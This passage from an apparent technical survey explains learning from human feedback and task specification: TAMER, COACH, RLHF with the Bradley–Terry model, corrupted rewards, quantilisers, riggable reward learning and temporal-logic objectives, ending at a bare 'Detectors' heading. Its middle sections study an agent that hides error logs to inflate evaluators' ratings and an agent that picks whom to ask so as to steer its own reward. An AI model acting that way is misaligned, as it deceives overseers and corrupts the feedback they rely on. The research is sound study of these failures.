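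In the other case, her estimates become accurate but her choices stay noisy, with a known β. The system can then infer how strongly she prefers one option to another from how often she picks each. If β is 1 and she picks thrillers three times as often as comedies, the difference in reward is log 3, or about 1.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an estimate based on running frequencies converges on the true rewards if the sum of the rewards is fixed in advance. The system can therefore learn more about her tastes when her choices stay noisy than when they become consistent, provided it knows which case applies.

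## Learning from human feedback: the methods and what is proved about them

People who cannot do a task themselves can often recognise when it is done well. Hardly anyone could steer every joint of a six-legged robot by hand, but anyone can see whether it is walking or lying on its back. Feedback also comes after the agent has acted, so it covers the situations the agent gets into, which recordings of an expert may never contain. But a person who presses a praise button sends only a number, and an engineer has to decide what it means.

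### Praise as a reward, a label or a comment

An engineer can treat praise as a reward and have the agent maximise its discounted sum. Suppose the cleaning robot is three steps from the kitchen and its trainer gives it a reward of 1 for each step towards it. With γ at 0.9 again, stepping forward and back for ever earns more than walking straight to the kitchen, so the robot never arrives. The vacuum robot kept dumping dirt for the same reason. The trainer would have to subtract at least 0.71 for every step back to make walking to the kitchen the best policy, and few trainers would work that out.

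*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that loops like this often appear when engineers treat praise as reward. The approach has still worked for a prosthetic arm and for a program in an online chat room. Trainers also tend to praise less as the agent improves, so if praise is the reward, the agent receives less reward for doing the task better.

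TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, treats each press as a label for the action just before it. The agent learns to predict how much praise each action will bring in each state, and always takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future praise, so the trainer has to plan ahead for it. If the way to the kitchen begins with a detour, she must praise the first step of the detour. She also needs 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so when the agent acts many times a second, TAMER spreads each press over several recent actions.

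TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whatever the agent usually does. Real trainers break this assumption: when MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog, the same step tended to earn praise after bad earlier runs and blame after good ones. Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore reads feedback as a comment on the current policy π. The quantity it assumes the trainer is reporting is the advantage,

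A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then following π, and V(s) is the value of following π from the start. Suppose three routes to the kitchen are worth 3, 2 and 1. For a robot that nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about +1. Once the robot nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of about −1, and the best route's own advantage has fallen from 2 to 0. A trainer who first praises a mediocre action, then scolds it, and gradually stops praising a good one is thus giving accurate feedback.

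After each press f, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s),

where α sets the size of the change and the gradient is the direction that makes the latest action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. If f equals the advantage on average, these changes point on average in the direction in which the expected return rises, and the policy converges to a local optimum, one that no small change would improve. The guarantee survives a trainer who is too generous by the same amount for every action in a state, because the excess cancels out on average. But it requires her to know the agent's current policy, including what it would do later, and she can only estimate that by watching.

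On a small wheeled robot, the two readings led to different behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick presses to teach a TAMER robot to stay put when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view it stayed, and the trainer praised it once. The robot then drove forward, because one press was a smaller label than the earlier burst and lowered the predicted praise for staying below the prediction for driving. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned three. However, the trainer was one of COACH's inventors, and two of the tasks needed teaching techniques that TAMER does not support.

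### Learning a reward model from comparisons

All these methods need a person to watch the agent, which is impractical if the agent must practise for thousands of hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour and trained a reward model to score the rest. Their procedure repeats four steps.

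1. The agent acts in its environment, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips side by side and picks the better one, calls it a tie, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network learns to give each step a reward that predicts the person's choices.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward, which produces new behaviour to cut into clips.

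In practice the steps run at the same time. To connect rewards with choices, step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. If the predicted rewards in clips A and B add up to r_A and r_B, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If the two totals are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A 50 per cent of the time. If A's total is higher by 1, it predicts 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. Chess ratings work in a similar way, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

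Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of −log P over the choices people made. If the network scores A 1 point higher than B, a vote for A adds 0.31 to this sum and a vote for B adds 1.31. When 73 people in 100 vote for A, the sum is smallest if A scores about 1 point higher than B.

Only the difference r_A − r_B appears in the formula, so totals of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as totals of 105 and 104. Christiano and colleagues set the arbitrary level by shifting the predicted rewards so that they average zero. This is harmless as long as all runs have the same length, as theirs did. If the agent can end a run early, adding a constant to the reward at every step favours longer runs if the constant is positive and shorter runs if it is negative.

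They also assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Under the plain formula, someone would pick a clip that is worse by 10 only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the network would distort its rewards to fit a single mistaken answer. Assuming some random answers keeps the predicted chance of a wrong answer from falling below 5 per cent.

People can also score clips instead of choosing between them. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. In simulated robot tasks, agents trained on comparisons also performed better than agents trained on exact scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. Developers now use the same method for language models, with people comparing two answers to a prompt instead of two clips, and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

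### What comparisons can identify

Comparisons can distinguish rewards that perfect demonstrations cannot. In the three-room corridor, an expert always walked towards room 3, both under reward A, which pays only for room 3, and under reward B, which also pays 2 for entering room 2. An evaluator now compares two long recordings that start in room 2. One shows the agent going straight to room 3 and is worth 10 under either reward. The other shows it going back to room 1 first and is worth 8.1 under A and 9.9 under B. If she discounts future rewards as the agent does and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, she picks the direct route 87 per cent of the time under A but only 52 per cent under B.

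In general, the evaluator's choice probabilities for every pair of possible histories determine the difference in return between any two histories. They therefore determine the return of every history up to one constant, which does not affect which policy is best (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). Comparisons cannot distinguish reward A from reward C, its shaped version, if all the recordings start in the same room. As with demonstrations, this ambiguity does harm only if something changes, such as the bypass opening. Someone can then film an agent using the bypass and ask the evaluator about that recording.

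The result depends on the evaluator's noise. If she never made a mistake, her answers would show which of two histories is better but not by how much. Suppose she ranks a spotless house above a tidy one and a tidy one above a flooded one. Values of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. A cleaning method that leaves the house spotless half the time and floods it otherwise is worth 5 on average under both sets of values. Compared with a method that always leaves the house tidy, it is worse under the first set and better under the second. Only the frequency of her mistakes shows how far apart the outcomes are, and only if those mistakes follow the assumed formula. The result also assumes unlimited data and an evaluator who sees everything that happened.

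### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

The last assumption often fails. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer may not see the web pages it read. Evaluators watching video of a simulated robot hand praised it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an agent learns from RLHF when people judge only what they can see.

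In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. Installing the driver adds 1 to the true reward and installing CUDA adds another 10, but a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If it hides a failure, the true reward falls by a further penalty, set to 1 here. The evaluator sees only the log. When the log shows that the driver was installed and contains nothing about CUDA, she cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failed attempt.

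In the first case below, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and when she sees such a log, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure. In the second case, CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, and she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a hidden failure.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value, case 1 | Apparent value, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Apparent value, case 2 |
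|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1 the best policy is to try CUDA openly, but RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. A visible failure gives a total of 1 − 5 = −4. When a failure is hidden, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5, so she averages the two and arrives at −2. Her estimate falls below −4 only if she puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does and makes her overestimate the result by more. An agent can meet this definition without intending to deceive anyone.

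The suspicion that corrects the fault in case 1 can cause a different fault in case 2, where the agent should stop after installing the driver. The evaluator is so suspicious that stopping looks terrible, so RLHF selects an open attempt to install CUDA, which will probably fail. The agent gives up 3.5 in true value to show that it is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, in which a policy accepts a worse real result to reduce the evaluator's underestimate.

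Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy's value is overestimated more or underestimated less, on average, than the best policy's. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that the data are unlimited. It relies on the fact that a policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate, so a worse policy can appear better only if at least one of these errors favours it. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular variant of RLHF that fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model.

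One remedy is to model the evaluator's beliefs. The learner assumes that she averaged over what she thought might have happened, rather than judging what did happen, and looks for rewards that would explain her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy. The method found the best policy in three of them, but one of those successes was luck, because the data in that setting still fitted harmful rewards.

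It failed in case 1. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices. If she thinks both are equally likely, rewards of 0 for success with messages on and 20 for success with messages off fit her choices as well as the true rewards of 10 and 10. An agent that adopts the false rewards will switch off error messages. Even without this ambiguity, the learner needs to know the probability the evaluator assigns to each history that could have produced each observation. In that case, small errors in these probabilities cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but nobody has a good way to measure the probabilities, which differ from person to person.

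*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the proposal less demanding by assuming that people think in terms of a few features. Suppose an evaluator of the cleaning robot cares about clean floors and lost letters. She gives a run 4 when she believes the floor is clean and no letter is missing, and −2 when she believes the floor is clean and one letter is gone. The learner infers that she values a clean floor at 4 and a lost letter at −6. If the robot later cleans the floor and hides two letters under the rug, she will give the run 4, but the learner can calculate that it deserves 4 − 12 = −8.

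If she had never suspected that a letter was missing, her scores would contain no information about letters. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all observations are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur. The learner must also know which features she uses, what she believed and what the robot actually did. Nobody can list a person's features exactly, but they show that a larger set is enough if it can express everything hers can. They suggest deriving such a set from the internal representations of large AI models. They have not yet tested the proposal.

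### Reward models that fit the data and mislead the agent

Even when evaluators see everything, a reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that the reward model that best fits the data can lead to a policy whose expected loss stays above a fixed amount, no matter how much data there is.

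In a housework version of the counterexample, a robot can wax the floor, which the family dislikes (−1), and dust the skirting boards, which they like slightly (0.1). The best choice is to dust without waxing. Nearly all the comparisons are between waxing with dusting and waxing without dusting, so they give an accurate estimate of what dusting is worth. Only one compares a waxed floor with an unwaxed one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the evaluator has a 27 per cent chance of picking the waxed floor by mistake. If that happens, the best-fitting model gives waxing a positive value, and the robot waxes every day, scoring about 1 less than the best choice would. Adding more comparisons between dusting and not dusting would make the model more accurate on data like its training data but would not correct this mistake.

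A pessimistic learner avoids this by considering all the rewards that fit the data reasonably well and choosing the policy that does best in the worst case. The estimated value of waxing comes from a single answer, so its worst case is bad, and the robot dusts without waxing. The expected loss then shrinks towards zero as the data grow, provided that the learner can tell how uncertain it is and the comparisons contain enough information about some good policy. For large neural networks, the usual substitute is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among three models to decide which clips to show people, and found that in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

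The agent's own learning makes the problem worse by moving the agent away from the behaviour that people judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies went on indefinitely. They addressed this by continuing to ask people to compare examples of the agent's latest behaviour. This corrects the model in the situations the agent now reaches, much as DAgger does for demonstrations. It assumes that people remain available and can judge the new behaviour correctly before the agent causes serious harm.

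Another remedy is to limit how far the policy may move from its starting point. Suppose a chatbot's reward model is wrong by 0.1 on average over the original chatbot's answers. If training never makes any answer more than five times as likely as before, the average error over the new answers is at most 0.5. Without a limit, training could settle on one rare answer that the reward model overrates by 1,000.

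Developers of language models usually apply a softer limit, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Because the penalty restrains only this average, a few rare answers can still become far more common. Both kinds of limit rely on the original policy sometimes behaving well and on the reward model being accurate for most of what that policy does. A tight limit also prevents the agent from learning good behaviour that the original policy hardly ever showed. Experiments with language models have since shown that real quality first rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its starting point.

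### Corrupted rewards

Sometimes the reward signal itself is false. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. Their model gives each state a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may differ from it. This covers faulty sensors, software bugs and deceived supervisors.

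If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can be relied on to do well. For every world there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption produces exactly the same readings, so an agent that does well in one does badly in the other. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann later used a similar proof to reach the same bound for people's preferences.

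Milder assumptions don't help much. Suppose there are 100 places where the robot can stand, at most two of them give false reward readings, most have a high true reward, and the robot can go anywhere and stay there. A robot that maximises its readings can still lose 0.99 per step compared with the best policy. A more careful robot that treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward can lose just as much. It eventually settles on the place whose reading seems most promising, but its observations can't rule out that this reading is false.

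In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where its sensor is broken, so it needs a way to check that reward from somewhere else. If it can ask someone in the kitchen how valuable showering is, the broken sensor no longer affects the answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that the robot can learn every true reward if it can get a report on each place either from a location known to be safe or from more than 2q locations, where q is the largest number of locations that could be corrupt. With q = 1, three reports are enough, because at most one can be corrupt and the majority must be right. The proof covers faults that depend on where the robot is when it receives the report, but not a supervisor who is wrong about showers wherever the robot asks her.

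If the robot cannot get such reports, it can optimise less hard. A quantiliser chooses at random among options with readings above a high threshold instead of taking the highest. For 1,000 places, one of them corrupt, Everitt and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.97. If high rewards are common enough for about 32 places to exceed it, the robot picks the corrupt one about 3 per cent of the time. Its average loss per step is then at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the agents that look for the highest reading.

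Quantilisation works much like a limit on how far the policy may move, because it prevents any single option from becoming much more likely than it would be under a random choice. It protects the robot only if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In most real tasks, the robot can't collect its reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues define a version for these tasks, but it requires too much data and computation to be practical.

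### Agents that influence what they are taught

Fresh feedback corrects an outdated reward model, but it also lets the agent's behaviour affect the reward function it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows the danger with a small simulation in which a child asks a parent which career to pursue. Money lies one step north of the child and a stethoscope one step south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 if the right career is banking, and reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 if it is medicine. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.1. The child treats the first answer from a parent as final and, without an answer, treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

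Suppose the child already knows that both parents would recommend medicine. Asking would leave it with the reward that is harder to earn, so it asks nobody and takes the money, which it values at 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1). By the standard the parents would have given, it has earned −0.1, when going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

Now suppose the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, and the child knows this too. It walks to the mother, hears an answer it could have predicted, then returns for the money and earns 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 0.4 more under either the banking or the medical reward, because the child would have incurred fewer walking penalties. It makes the detour because banking becomes the official reward only if the mother recommends it aloud.

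Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change which reward it expects to learn on average. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of the rewards would lead the agent to choose an action that is certain to be worse under every reward it might learn. An unriggable process can still cause problems. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a chess program plays white or black, and before the toss the program can reverse its goal, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Whatever the program does, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the program reverses its goal.

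A stronger condition, uninfluenceability, rules this out. It requires the right reward to depend only on facts the agent cannot change, so that asking a question can only reveal the answer. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer defines the reward as the one the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother and asking her. A child with this goal gains nothing by avoiding the question or choosing a more convenient parent. In a version where the parents' answers are independent and unknown, the child with the original goal asks the father because he is closer, and gets an average reward of 2.45 by the mother's standard. The child with the new goal walks further to ask the mother and gets 5.0.

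The conversion assumes that the agent can work out what would have happened under the default policy, and that someone has defined "mother" and "asking" in terms a machine can use. The designer must also settle these matters in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can change the learning process while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Avoiding such changes conflicts with the advice to keep collecting feedback and correcting the reward model.

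How serious the conflict is depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The child in the simulation knows how each answer would change its reward and plans accordingly. In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, the agent maximises the current reward model, and training does not directly reward it for behaviour that would change people's later answers. It can still gain from misleading people now, because their mistaken choices enter the training data for the next reward model.

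## Writing the task down: the methods and what is proved about them

To write a task down, a designer has to find a form that a machine can use and that fits the task in every situation the agent will meet.

### Forms of direct specification

The most common form is a reward function written by hand, like the numbers for the bedroom and the kitchen. A goal state is a simple case in which the designer rewards only one situation, such as the robot standing on its charger. In both forms, the reward depends only on the present step.

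A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a small memory. It has a few internal states, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each move. If the robot should pick up the post and then take it to the study, the designer defines one state for "no post yet" and one for "carrying the post", and gives a reward for entering the study only in the second. A formula in temporal logic can state the same requirement in one line, and software can convert the formula into a reward machine.

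A designer who uses a verifier, such as a set of tests for a computer program, does not have to describe how to do the work, but a flawed test will reward flawed work.

An instruction in ordinary language is the easiest form to write, but something has to interpret it. A language model can translate it into code for a reward function, and the agent then optimises the translation. The model can also judge from a record of the agent's behaviour whether it followed the instruction, in which case the model acts as a reward model and can make the same kinds of mistake.

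Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compare specifying a task to programming, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program and the policy as the output. A good program works on every input, but designers often have to change their rewards when the environment changes. Rewards work best when everything that matters can be measured in a common unit, such as money or time, but few people could put a price on a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor.

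### A penalty that works in one house and fails in another

In a small example from Littman and colleagues, the right penalty depends on the environment, and in some environments no penalty works. In a household version, the robot has to reach the kitchen without bumping into anything. It can squeeze past a table (action a₁) or cross a wet floor (action a₂). If it squeezes past the table, it always bumps the table once, then reaches the kitchen on the next step. If it crosses the wet floor, it reaches the kitchen safely on the next step with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it slips and stays wedged against a cabinet for ever. The robot should always cross the wet floor, because that succeeds with probability 1 − p and squeezing past the table never succeeds.

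The designer pays 1 for reaching the kitchen, subtracts r for every step spent touching furniture, and uses a discount of 0.8. Going past the table is worth 0.8 − r. On the wet floor, a safe crossing is worth 0.8, and getting stuck loses r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r, so the average is

0.8(1 − p) − 5pr.

| Penalty r | Past the table | Wet floor, p = 0.1 | Wet floor, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
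| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.22 | −0.94 |
| 10 | −9.20 | −4.28 | −14.44 |

When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 produces the intended choice. When p is 0.3, no penalty does, because raising r by 1 lowers the value of the wet floor by 1.5 and the value of the table route by only 1. The designer could get the right choice only by rewarding the robot with more than 0.48 for each step in contact with furniture, which would cause other problems.

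Penalties stop working once the slip probability p reaches 0.2. Raising the discount factor, so that the robot gives more weight to future rewards, lowers this threshold. With a discount factor of 0.99, a slip probability of 0.01 is already too high, because being stuck forever then counts as 100 bumps. The task is to avoid bumps entirely, so one bump should count as a failure just as much as a hundred, but the reward adds them up.

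### From a formula to an automaton

Linear temporal logic can express this task directly. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking that computer systems behave correctly. Its formulas combine simple statements about the current state, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", using "and", "or", "not" and the time operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Balancing a pole on a cart is written as "always upright", and driving a taxi as "eventually (passenger aboard and eventually passenger delivered)". A rule for emergencies might be "always (if there is a spill, then eventually it is mopped up)".

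If b means "touching furniture" and g means "in the kitchen", the robot's task is "not b until g". Software converts this formula into an automaton, a machine with three possible states that runs alongside the environment.

| Memory | Report on the new state | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | g is true | succeeded | 1 |
| undecided | b is true and g is false | failed | 0 |
| undecided | neither is true | undecided | 0 |
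| succeeded or failed | anything | unchanged | 0 |

After each action, detectors check whether b and g are true, the automaton updates its memory, and the agent receives the reward. The agent observes both its position and the memory. Together they contain everything about the past that matters for the reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning works again. Tracking the memory makes the problem larger. In one test by Littman and colleagues, attaching the automaton for a more complicated formula turned a grid of 25 squares into a problem with 98 states.

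In the house, squeezing past the table now earns nothing, because the automaton has already recorded a failure when the robot reaches the kitchen. Crossing the wet floor is worth 0.8(1 − p), which is positive for every p below 1. The intended action a₂ therefore wins whatever the slip probability is. (The paper names a₁ at this point, but its argument requires a₂.)

Littman and colleagues also mention using the memory to penalise only the first bump. This helps less, because the penalty then has to exceed 0.8p/(1 − p), which is about 0.34 when p is 0.3 and 7.2 when p is 0.9, so the designer still needs to know something about the floor. Rewarding the agent for reaching the kitchen only if no bump has occurred removes that need. An engineer who ends every training run at the first bump gets the same result without any logic, because she has built the "failed" state by hand.

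If a clean record is the only standard, the robot can earn nothing more after one bump, so it has no reason to go on to the kitchen or to avoid breaking the rest of the furniture. The designer would have to add clauses for what she wants after a failure.

An agent also follows a formula exactly as written. In the grid test, the task was to avoid blue squares until reaching a red one, and to reach a green square after the red one. Under the best policy, the agent went around a wall of blue squares to reach red, then straight through the wall to green, because "until" lifts the ban on blue once the agent has reached red. This is correct if blue squares are dangerous only on the way to red, but if the agent must never enter them, as with the cat's bed, the designer should have written "always".

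### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. They treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. The rankings let a designer distinguish between failures, such as walking into a fire and never leaving the starting square. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey, even if the designer knows the environment perfectly.

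In one of their examples, a robot cleans a bedroom and then a kitchen, and can vacuum or mop each. The family wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped, and doesn't mind which. The rewards for vacuuming and mopping are v₁ and m₁ in the bedroom, and v₂ and m₂ in the kitchen. The acceptable plans are worth v₁ + γm₂ and m₁ + γv₂. The unacceptable plans, vacuuming both rooms or mopping both, are worth v₁ + γv₂ and m₁ + γm₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the acceptable plans cannot both be worth more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

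The difficulty disappears if the robot's state includes what it did in the bedroom, because the reward in the kitchen can then depend on that. Bowling and colleagues used the same fix for the family that alternates the order of the rooms. It also works for another of Abel and colleagues' tasks, in which an agent on a grid may pick any direction but must then always move that way.

Such tasks are not rare among small random problems. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies are not a fair sample of what people want, so we can't tell from these results how often the problem arises in practice.

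Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from them in a single action, and solves a system of linear inequalities for the reward. They tried it on a grid with a fire and a goal, where the agent sometimes slips sideways when it moves. They counted two very cautious policies as acceptable, and an agent trained on the constructed reward quickly learned one of them. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

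The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment. It can handle several environments at once, but a task may have a suitable reward in each environment and no single reward that works in all of them.

### What discounting does to "eventually"

A reward machine has memory, so it can express the two-room task. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that memory is not always enough, because future rewards are discounted.

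Suppose the formula is "eventually reach the charger". The robot can take a lift, which brings it to the charger at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps it for good. It can also go to a door that opens with probability q at each step and leads straight to the charger. The door always opens in the end, so the formula favours the door. If the designer pays 1 for arriving, the lift is worth 0.9 and the door is worth

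γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

With γ at 0.99 and q at 0.5, the door's value is 0.98 and the robot chooses correctly. If q is 0.01, the door's value is only about 0.50 and the robot takes the lift. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases that value to 0.99, but if q is 0.0001, it is again about 0.50.

Choosing the rewards more cleverly does not solve the problem. Alur and colleagues show that for one fixed layout, every discounted reward machine favours the wrong policy under some transition probabilities, even if the reward may depend on the entire history. Any discount makes rewards beyond a certain number of steps negligible. If the door is slow enough, waiting for it looks the same, over the steps that count, as waiting for a door that never opens. The same argument works for "always avoid b".

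Some methods translate formulas into discounted rewards correctly if the discount is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know when it starts to learn. In related methods, engineers set such a parameter to a high default value.

Maximising the long-run average reward instead of the discounted sum solves part of the problem. If the robot receives 1 at every step after it reaches the charger, its average reward equals its probability of getting there, however long that takes. This works for "eventually" and for "always". For "visit the charger again and again for ever", no single reward machine of this kind works in every environment. A robot that visits very rarely but never stops visiting satisfies the formula, yet its average reward can be lower than that of a robot that visits often but has some chance of never reaching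 the charger.

The task determines whether the discount or the formula is wrong. If q is 0.0001, the door takes 10,000 steps to open on average, and many people would rather have a 90 per cent chance of a charged robot now. The discounted reward is right for them, because "eventually" is a poor description of what they want.

### How much experience a formula needs

For discounted rewards, a designer using a suitable learning algorithm can calculate in advance how many trial steps will be enough to find a nearly optimal policy, given the size of the environment and the desired accuracy and confidence. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that such a guarantee is possible for a temporal logic formula only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the charger within 100 steps" meets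 this condition, but "eventually reach the charger" and "never bump into anything" do not.

The proof can be illustrated with a robot and two buttons. One button opens the charger's door and the other locks it permanently, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Each press works with probability p and otherwise does nothing. Until a press works, the robot can only guess which button to prefer. If p is 0.00001, there is a 99 per cent chance that 1,000 practice presses will all do nothing. To be 90 per cent confident of choosing correctly, the robot needs at least log(0.2)/log(1 − p) presses, which is about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and 161,000 if p is 0.00001. The robot doesn't know p, so no number of presses fixed in advance is guaranteed to be enough.

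Discounting rewards avoids the difficulty by making the mistake unimportant. With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.00001, even the right button is worth only about 0.001, so a robot that picks the wrong one is still nearly optimal by that standard. The guarantee for discounted rewards covers slow outcomes only because discounting gives them so little weight.

Yang and colleagues also ran several existing temporal-logic algorithms on problems of this type. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the experience needed for a 90 per cent chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such guarantee exists for formulas that require the agent to always stay safe.

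These results concern the worst-case environment. If the designer knows that every possible transition has at least a certain probability, say one in a thousand, the guarantee holds again. An algorithm can also report how far its policy may be from the best one, though sometimes it can only report that the policy could be as bad as any.

### Formulas that expire

Another option is to change what the formula means. Littman and colleagues propose geometric linear temporal logic, in which each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Always g" then requires g to hold until the operator expires, and "eventually g" requires g to happen before then.

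Suppose one action keeps the robot in a safe place forever, and another lets it slip out with probability 0.001 at each step. Under the ordinary "always", the first action succeeds with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, so a tiny error in the estimated risk can reverse the agent's judgement of an action. If the "always" requirement instead expires with probability 0.1 at each step, the second action succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. Small errors in the agent's knowledge then cause only small losses, and the agent can learn from a limited amount of experience.

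The new formula is learnable because it no longer allows unlimited time, but this also makes the agent favour faster routes. An "eventually" that expires with probability 0.01 per step ranks the lift and the slow door exactly as a discount of 0.99 does, so the robot takes the lift when q is 0.01.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, found a general condition behind such cases. An objective gives each infinite history a score. It is uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two histories that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective is learnable with a guarantee.

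Discounted rewards meet the condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps changes the total by less than 0.01. The ordinary "eventually" does not meet it, because a robot that has not reached the charger after a million steps may still reach it, so the score can be 0 or 1 however long the shared beginning is. Yang and colleagues show that reward machines and expiring formulas both meet the condition, as does a translation with two discounts that approximates ordinary temporal logic. They also prove that a program can learn an objective if another program can calculate the objective's score to any required accuracy.

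A learnable objective can still be hard to learn. For a formula with one operator that expires with probability 0.1 per step, the proof uses an H of 44 for a tolerance of 0.01. H rises to about 460 with two such operators and about 4,600 with three. The algorithm in the proof treats each possible history of length H as a separate state, and five rooms and four actions give more than 10⁵⁷ histories of 44 steps. Practical methods use the automaton's compact memory instead of full histories.

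Under the two theorems by Yang and colleagues, a designer can either keep "eventually" and do without a guarantee, or limit how long she will wait and get a guarantee for the revised task. The limit changes the task little when there is already a deadline, such as cleaning the house by six o'clock. A guarantee is also possible for a verifier that checks a finished answer, because a finished answer has a fixed length. The limit matters more for rules such as "never hit the cat", which have no natural end.

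### Detectors

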